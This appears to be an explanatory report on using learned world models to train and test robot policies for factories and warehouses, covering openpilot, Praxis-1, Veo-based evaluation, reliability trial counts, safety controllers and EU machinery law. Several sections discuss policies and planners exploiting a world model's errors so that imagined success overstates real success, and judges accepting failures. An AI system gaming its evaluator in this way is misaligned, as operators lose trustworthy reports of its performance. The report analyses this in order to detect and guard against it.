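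Nothing published about the investigation connects the crashes to flaws in a simulator. One of the two fatal crashes happened in February 2026, before the general release of 0.11, in a car running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outsiders. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out that openpilot may not have been in control even where the device was on. In some cars it only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports Comma.ai's warnings that stationary vehicles can impair openpilot's cruise control and that the car's braking force is deliberately limited.

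There is evidence that policies exploited the older simulators and that the results reached customers. Neither comma.ai's release posts nor the reports on the crashes document a released policy exploiting the learned simulator. That is mildly encouraging after nine months, but a shortcut can look like an ordinary driving error, and finding it takes a deliberate search.

### What the fleet can correct

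Customers' recordings have helped comma.ai find such causes. In 2019 drivers complained that their cars were leaving clearly marked lanes. The engineers collected similar cases, noticed that all occurred in bright daylight, and found that their labelling software had labelled sunlight on the bonnet as a lane line. They corrected the labels and retrained the model. In 2020, complaints about cars cutting long bends at night led them to another labelling error.

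Collecting data from more devices doesn't correct an error that all the devices share. In 2017 openpilot drifted slightly to the right, and the company knew about the drift for months before it found the main cause. As the devices warmed up, their motion sensors became biased in the same direction on every device. More recordings would have repeated the error, much like the faulty labels in the Wall task.

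### How much of this a factory shares

A car already has a driver who is always ready to take over, at no extra cost. Giving every warehouse robot its own attendant would remove most of the reason to buy the robot. The robot therefore has to be far more reliable without help, although it can often stop safely when something looks wrong, which a car in fast traffic can't.

Openpilot's task is also narrower than a robot arm's. The policy controls a path and a speed, and is meant to avoid touching anything. A car half a metre off course can still reach its recorded future. So can an arm that has drifted two centimetres on its way to a bin, and future anchoring might teach it to return. But if the arm has dropped the part, no movement of the empty gripper leads to a recorded future in which the part lands in the bin. A world model forced to end there would have to make the part reappear, so the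 training would build in optimism bias.

One robot arm would need almost five years of continuous work to record 2.5 million minutes, but a hundred arms would need only about two and a half weeks. Variety is harder to get than volume. Comma.ai's customers drive on different roads in all weathers, and whenever they take the wheel they demonstrate what a person would do. A hundred arms packing the same boxes mostly record the same few movements, and no one demonstrates the correct movement when a grasp fails unless the operator arranges for it.

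## What this means for factories and warehouses

Boston Dynamics sells Stretch, a mobile robot arm that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. The company says Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and unload about 800,000 more each week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). At that volume, a one per cent failure rate would mean 8,000 mishandled boxes a week.

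These figures come from daily operation, but the manufacturer did the counting. They measure volume, not how many boxes arrived intact, and they are not evidence about world models. Robots that depend on world models are at an earlier stage, and most public information about them comes from product launches and short trials.

### Praxis-1 and the new humanoids

Runway, best known for its video generators, released the world action model Praxis-1 on 11 November 2026. The model has 27 billion parameters, and anyone may download and adapt it. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) names three partners that run it on their own robots: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on a six-jointed industrial arm, and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot.

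On NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, Praxis-1 completed 46.2 per cent of 1,200 episodes, compared with 28.0 per cent for π0.5. This was the best result for a world action model, but Praxis-1 still failed in more than half of the episodes.

The only public result from a partner's work is much smaller. Runway reported that the Noble Machines robot learned to handle warehouse planks from thirty minutes of examples and cleared a disordered pile in six of ten attempts (O'Shei, 2026, *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*). With ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 26 to 88 per cent.

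Before the release, Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) described the partner tests as a check on efficacy and safety. Neither announcement gives hours worked, items handled or failures at the partners' sites. Two of the partner videos play at double speed, so a buyer should ask how long each task takes.

The same announcement compares two kinds of training video. After fine-tuning, models first trained on web video placed objects with an error of 16.1 centimetres, compared with 16.0 for models trained on recordings of remotely operated robots. This supports Runway's argument that cheap web video can replace expensive robot recordings, but an error of 16 centimetres would put many parts outside their tray.

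There is even less industrial evidence for other humanoids. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Homes vary more than a packing station does, so the 56 per cent rate doesn't apply to factories.

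R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes, is so far only a product launch, covered in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026). 1X has announced a world model that generates actions for NEO, its $20,000 home robot, but the announcement doesn't establish how well the robot works.

Developers acknowledge the gap between a demonstration and a working product. Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026) records a forum of six Chinese robotics and world-model companies. The chair, Tao Dacheng, said that a demonstration measures the best run and deployment measures the worst. Ren Guanghui of the robot maker AgiBot described videos from Sora and Cosmos 3 in which an object sticks to a gripper that may never have grasped it, an example of optimism bias in current commercial models.

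### How hard each system searches its model

For a buyer, how a robot or its developer uses a world model's predictions matters more than whether the robot has one. The more behaviours the robot or developer compares using those predictions, the greater the risk of exploiting the model's errors.

| Use of the world model | What selects for high scores | Examples | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search at run time | A planner, before each movement | V-JEPA 2's laboratory arms | A new scene leads the planner to a new error |
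| Training in imagination | A learning algorithm, before release | WoVR, World-Gymnast | The policy learns a trick that works only in the model |
| World action model trained by imitation | Nothing | Praxis-1 | Ordinary mistakes, especially in unfamiliar scenes |
| Testing only | A developer choosing between policies | Runway's GWM-Robotics, Veo | The developer picks the wrong policy |

Run-time search is the hardest case to test before release because every new scene starts a new search. Tian and colleagues found that, with the same model and planner, longer planning halved the number of problems solved on one task but did not reduce it on another.

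A policy trained inside a world model may have learned a bad habit, but the habit stays the same, so physical trials can find it. WoVR used this kind of training to raise the success rate of a Franka arm to 80 per cent. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained in two world models achieved 25 and 30 per cent of the progress needed to lift a bottle with a real AgileX robot, up from 10 per cent with imitation alone. These gains are useful, but none of these policies is close to ready for unattended work.

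World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes reconstructing a real task as an interactive 3D simulation, varying the objects, lighting and physics, and training policies there. The company says that policies trained this way, without any real training data, work for hours on physical robots. Matching the simulation to the real task reduces the errors a policy can exploit, but training can still exploit any that remain.

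A world action model trained by imitation learns to copy recorded actions and predict video. A wrong prediction can still cause a wrong movement, but the movement wasn't selected because of the error. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines world action models by what they predict, so a buyer can't tell from the name how the developer trained one. Liu and colleagues improved a world action model by reinforcement learning inside a video model, where it can learn to exploit the video model's errors. Liang and colleagues had a judge choose between several imagined futures, which amounts to search at run time.

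People can also use a world model to make demonstrations. In Wang, Syed and colleagues' *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a person steers a simulated robot inside the model, and a policy then learns to imitate the recordings. Across tasks that include packing boxes, these policies did about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real data. The person isn't maximising a score, so they have little reason to exploit the model's errors. Some demonstrations may still succeed only because the model mispredicted a contact.

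A developer who uses a world model only to test policies still performs a very small search when choosing the best one. Suppose eight policies all succeed 80 per cent of the time and each gets 300 imagined attempts. Each score then has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the highest score will overstate its policy's success rate by about 3.3 points on average. Testing the winner on fresh imagined attempts removes that inflation, but not any bias in the model.

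### How well imagined success matches real success

WorldGym, the video model in which World-Gymnast later trained its policies, began as a test environment. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy, in both the LIBERO simulator and WorldGym, with GPT-4o judging the videos WorldGym generated. Some of WorldGym's training data came from OpenVLA, so the researchers added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create policies unfamiliar to the model.

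| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial suite | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object suite | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal suite | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long suite | 47% | 16% |
| With a little noise, all suites | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise, all suites | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise, all suites | 0% | 12% |

The model underrated the familiar policy and overrated the unfamiliar ones, but Quevedo and colleagues point out that it ranked each group in the right order, from the easiest suite to the hardest and from the least noise to the most.

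The two rankings no longer agree when the two groups are combined. Averaged over the four suites, ordinary OpenVLA succeeds 66.5 per cent of the time in LIBERO and 42 per cent in the world model. The slightly noisy version succeeds 9 per cent of the time in LIBERO and 50 per cent in the world model. A developer choosing between them by their success in the world model would have picked the noisy version. Its score there has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the reversal could be chance, but the world model's scores clearly failed to reflect a difference of more than 50 points in LIBERO.

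GPT-4o rarely marked failures as successes when Quevedo and colleagues tested it on real and simulator recordings, so most of the false successes probably came from the generated video. Other judges make this mistake more often. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a check on 48 physical episodes in which the judge marked six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other errors.

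Results from a later version of WorldGym had a correlation of 0.78 with success on real robots, according to Paper Notes' summary, *WorldGym*.

Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison with real robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would show. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 physical trials, including tests in altered scenes.

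Veo ranked the eight policies accurately but predicted less success than the robots achieved. It also ranked four kinds of change by how much they harmed the best policy's performance. New distracting objects did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. In many of the generated videos with an unfamiliar object, the robot went for a familiar one instead, such as a banana when the instruction named a pink brush. A warehouse operator adding a new product would want to know about this kind of error before the robot starts filling orders for it.

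The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people scored the videos. Sometimes an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper handled another one, and small objects were especially hard to predict.

Several newer models agree with real or simulated results more closely, at least on average.

- Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, compared eight policies in Runway's GWM-Robotics with results from real Franka arms. About ten people graded each of 1,450 imagined rollouts. The correlation was 0.95, but with only eight policies the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99.
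- *PrimeSim* (2026) put eight policies in exactly the same order as the LIBERO simulator, with an average gap of 2.8 points. A version of Wan 2.2 in the same test underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points.
- *ProWorld* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.95 with physical results across 12 pairs of policy and task. Ctrl-World reached 0.33 and Cosmos 3 Nano 0.67.

A straight line fitted to ProWorld's results explains why a model can rank policies well and still be wrong about each one:

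imagined success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

In the world model, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 11 per cent of the time, and a perfect one about 93 per cent. When the training data included no recordings of failures, the figure for the policy that never succeeds was about 18 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that Ctrl-World also narrowed the gap between weak and strong policies, overestimating the weak ones most. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier in both models tested than on real robots, although each comparison used only five real attempts.

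When a world model's scores understate the differences between policies, its use in industry is seriously limited, because good policies there differ by fractions of a percentage point. A policy with a real success rate of 99 per cent fails ten times as often as one with 99.9 per cent, but on ProWorld's fitted line they score 91.7 and 92.4 per cent. Even if that line were exactly right, detecting the difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 21,000 imagined attempts with each policy.

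A world model that matches real trials on one task may not match them on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on a Unitree G1 humanoid. One model's error in predicting the stage at which a policy fails was twice as large for sweeping up trash as for collecting clothes. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a test model should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its rank. Even if two policies have the same success rate, one that crushes the box when it fails is riskier than one that misses it.

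### Why the training model can't approve the policy

The policies in the Veo study learned from demonstrations on real robots and were not rewarded for finding errors in Veo, so Veo's good ranking of them is evidence only about policies of that kind. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a modelling error.

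Suppose a world model shows success for 95 per cent of attempts that would really succeed and 20 per cent of those that would really fail. A policy that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 65 per cent in the model. A developer then trains the policy in the same model until 80 per cent of its failures are ones the model shows as successes. The policy now scores 89 per cent in the model, even if its real success rate is still 60 per cent.

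Suppose a policy scores 89 per cent in a learned world model but succeeds less than 75 per cent of the time on the real robot. Another policy, trained only on demonstrations, scores 76 per cent in the model and succeeds 75 per cent of the time in reality. A developer who chose between them by their scores in the model would approve the worse one. Running more attempts in the model wouldn't help, because that would make the 89 per cent figure more precise without correcting the model's errors.

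Sharma and colleagues tested World-Gymnast's policy both in the world model used to train it and on physical arms. Only the results on the physical arms are independent evidence that the policy improved.

A second world model is a better test than the first, but it isn't fully independent if it was trained on the same recordings or built from the same video generator. The ensemble that Tian and colleagues tried on the Wall task probably had this weakness.

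If a customer buys everything from one supplier, the same world-model errors could affect both the training and the testing of a robot. Runway, for example, offers a policy model, policy evaluation and synthetic training data, all powered by its world model GWM-1. There is no evidence that this has happened to a Runway customer, and a policy trained by imitation has less opportunity to exploit shared errors than one trained by reinforcement learning. A buyer can still ask for results from physical robots.

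### How many trials reliability takes

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

With thirty trials, the bound is 9.5 per cent. A robot that failed that often would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing all thirty without a failure. The last column of the table applies each bound to a robot that picks one item every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, or 5,760 items.

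| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,491 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 547 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 335 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 57 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.6 |

Most of the physical experiments with robot arms used between 10 and 50 trials per task. That many trials is enough to show that one training method beats another by a wide margin, but it would take far more to show that a robot is ready to work a shift in a factory or warehouse.

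At this pace, a success rate of 99 per cent means about 58 failures a day. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each one, that takes almost two hours. Many failures take less time than this, because a robot that detects an empty gripper can try again. If the second attempt also succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the first, fewer than one item a day still needs help. However, the robot will not try again if it picks the wrong item and does not detect the error.

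A robot that meets the target can still fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the 0.1 per cent target, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The test needs about 4,740 trials if the plan allows one failure, and about 6,300 if it allows two. The developer has to fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because continuing until the result looks good also selects for luck.

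At one item every ten seconds, 3,000 picks take a little over eight hours. A laboratory with a few cups and a table seldom runs that many, because supervising the robot and resetting the scene are expensive. A warehouse has an advantage because new goods arrive anyway.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the work to come. Suppose a warehouse stocks 2,000 products and the robot always fails on 20 of them. Testing 50 products 60 times each also gives 3,000 trials, but there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 20 is among them. The robot could pass every trial and then fail on one pick in a hundred. Drawing each test item at random from actual orders would expose the problem within a few hundred picks.

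Attempts simulated in a world model can't replace real trials. Three thousand successes in the model put an upper bound only on the failure rate inside it, where a false success looks exactly like a real one.

### Safety functions that don't depend on the policy

A learned policy should not be the only thing between a moving arm and a person. In a conventional robot cell, a separate safety controller limits speed and force, keeps the arm inside a permitted space and cuts power when someone presses the emergency stop. Scanners can also slow or stop the robot as a person approaches. In simplified form, the distance at which it must begin to stop is

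person's speed × (detection time + stopping time) + robot's speed × detection time + braking distance + measurement allowance

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that moves at 1 metre a second. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes another 0.4, the person covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The arm moves 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.2 metres while braking. The safety controller therefore has to act when the person and the arm are 1.1 metres apart, plus the allowance. This distance is the same whether the policy chose the movement for a good reason or because of an error in its world model, as long as the arm stays within its speed limit.

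These functions protect people from the robot's movement but do little to protect the goods. A gripper can crush a carton of eggs with less force than the limit for contact with a person, and a robot moving at a safe speed can still put the wrong medicine in a parcel.

The Gemini Robotics Team found examples of both kinds of hazard by editing dangerous objects into the first image and using Veo to predict what the policy would do. In one prediction, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced these behaviours on a real robot with props. Separation monitoring could have stopped the first, but the second would not trigger a safety function, because nobody was near and the arm moved normally.

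Some hazards also depend on what the robot is holding. A contact that is harmless with an empty gripper can injure someone if the gripper holds a knife. Stopping a robot doesn't always make it safe. A legged humanoid may fall if an emergency stop cuts its power, and a gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a 16-billion-parameter policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, that runs on a workstation beside the robot instead of on board. If the connection to a robot controlled this way fails, the safety controller has to bring the robot to a safe state without waiting for an instruction from the policy.

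### Standards and law

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition replaced the one from 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding space. Part 2 now also contains the requirements for people and robots working close together, which used to be in a separate document. The standard concerns injury, so a robot can meet it and still often pick the wrong item.

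In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as such systems built into a machine to ensure a safety function. A policy that only decides how to pick up a box should fall outside this category if a conventional controller performs the safety functions, which is a practical reason to keep the policy separate from that controller. The manufacturer and its assessor decide whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

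The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems with some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An operator who changes a machine, physically or digitally, can become legally responsible as its manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not foresee the change and it creates a new hazard. Retraining a policy on site could count as such a change in some cases.

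The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain products that need outside assessment. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to these products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the negotiations also covered the Act's overlap with machinery law. Manufacturers should therefore plan from the amended text.

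### A staged release

The experiments suggest a sequence of steps an operator could follow to introduce a robot that depends on a world model. The sequence is inferred from their results and is not an established standard. A robot that handles glass would need stricter limits than one that moves parcels.

1. Ask the supplier what searches the model, when, and how many candidates it compares. A planner that compares a million plans needs a larger uncertainty penalty than one that compares a hundred.

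2. Record several hundred real attempts and label the kinds of failure separately, including damage and wrong items. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, a rising success rate hid a sharp rise in wrong-drawer errors. Score the same recordings with the judge to find out which failures it accepts.

3. Test the world model on actions that should fail. Weaken a grip, release a part early or add noise to the policy, and compare the prediction with the robot's result. A model that gives a noisy policy a 50 per cent success rate when the real rate is 9 per cent isn't fit to choose between policies.

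4. Use a world model that did not train the policy to discard weak candidates and look for hazards. The Veo results support both uses. They do not support approving a robot on imagined results alone.

5. If the robot plans at run time, carry out plans from early, middle and late in the search. A success rate that falls as the search continues is a sign of exploitation. Begin with a strong uncertainty penalty and reduce it gradually, as Li and colleagues' trials with walking robots suggest.

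6. Run supervised physical trials with all the safety functions active and items drawn at random from real orders. Set the number of trials from the failure rate that the business can accept. For 0.1 per cent, that means about 3,000 without a failure.

7. Start production with cheap, sturdy goods and an independent check at the exit, such as a scale and a barcode reader. Together they catch many wrong or missing items that the safety functions and the robot's own judge would let through. Add fragile or valuable products only after the robot has a record on similar ones.

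8. Repeat the tests after any change to the policy, the world model, the judge or the speed of the planning computer. This includes improvements, since a method that Sims and colleagues tested failed on several tasks when they gave it a perfect model.
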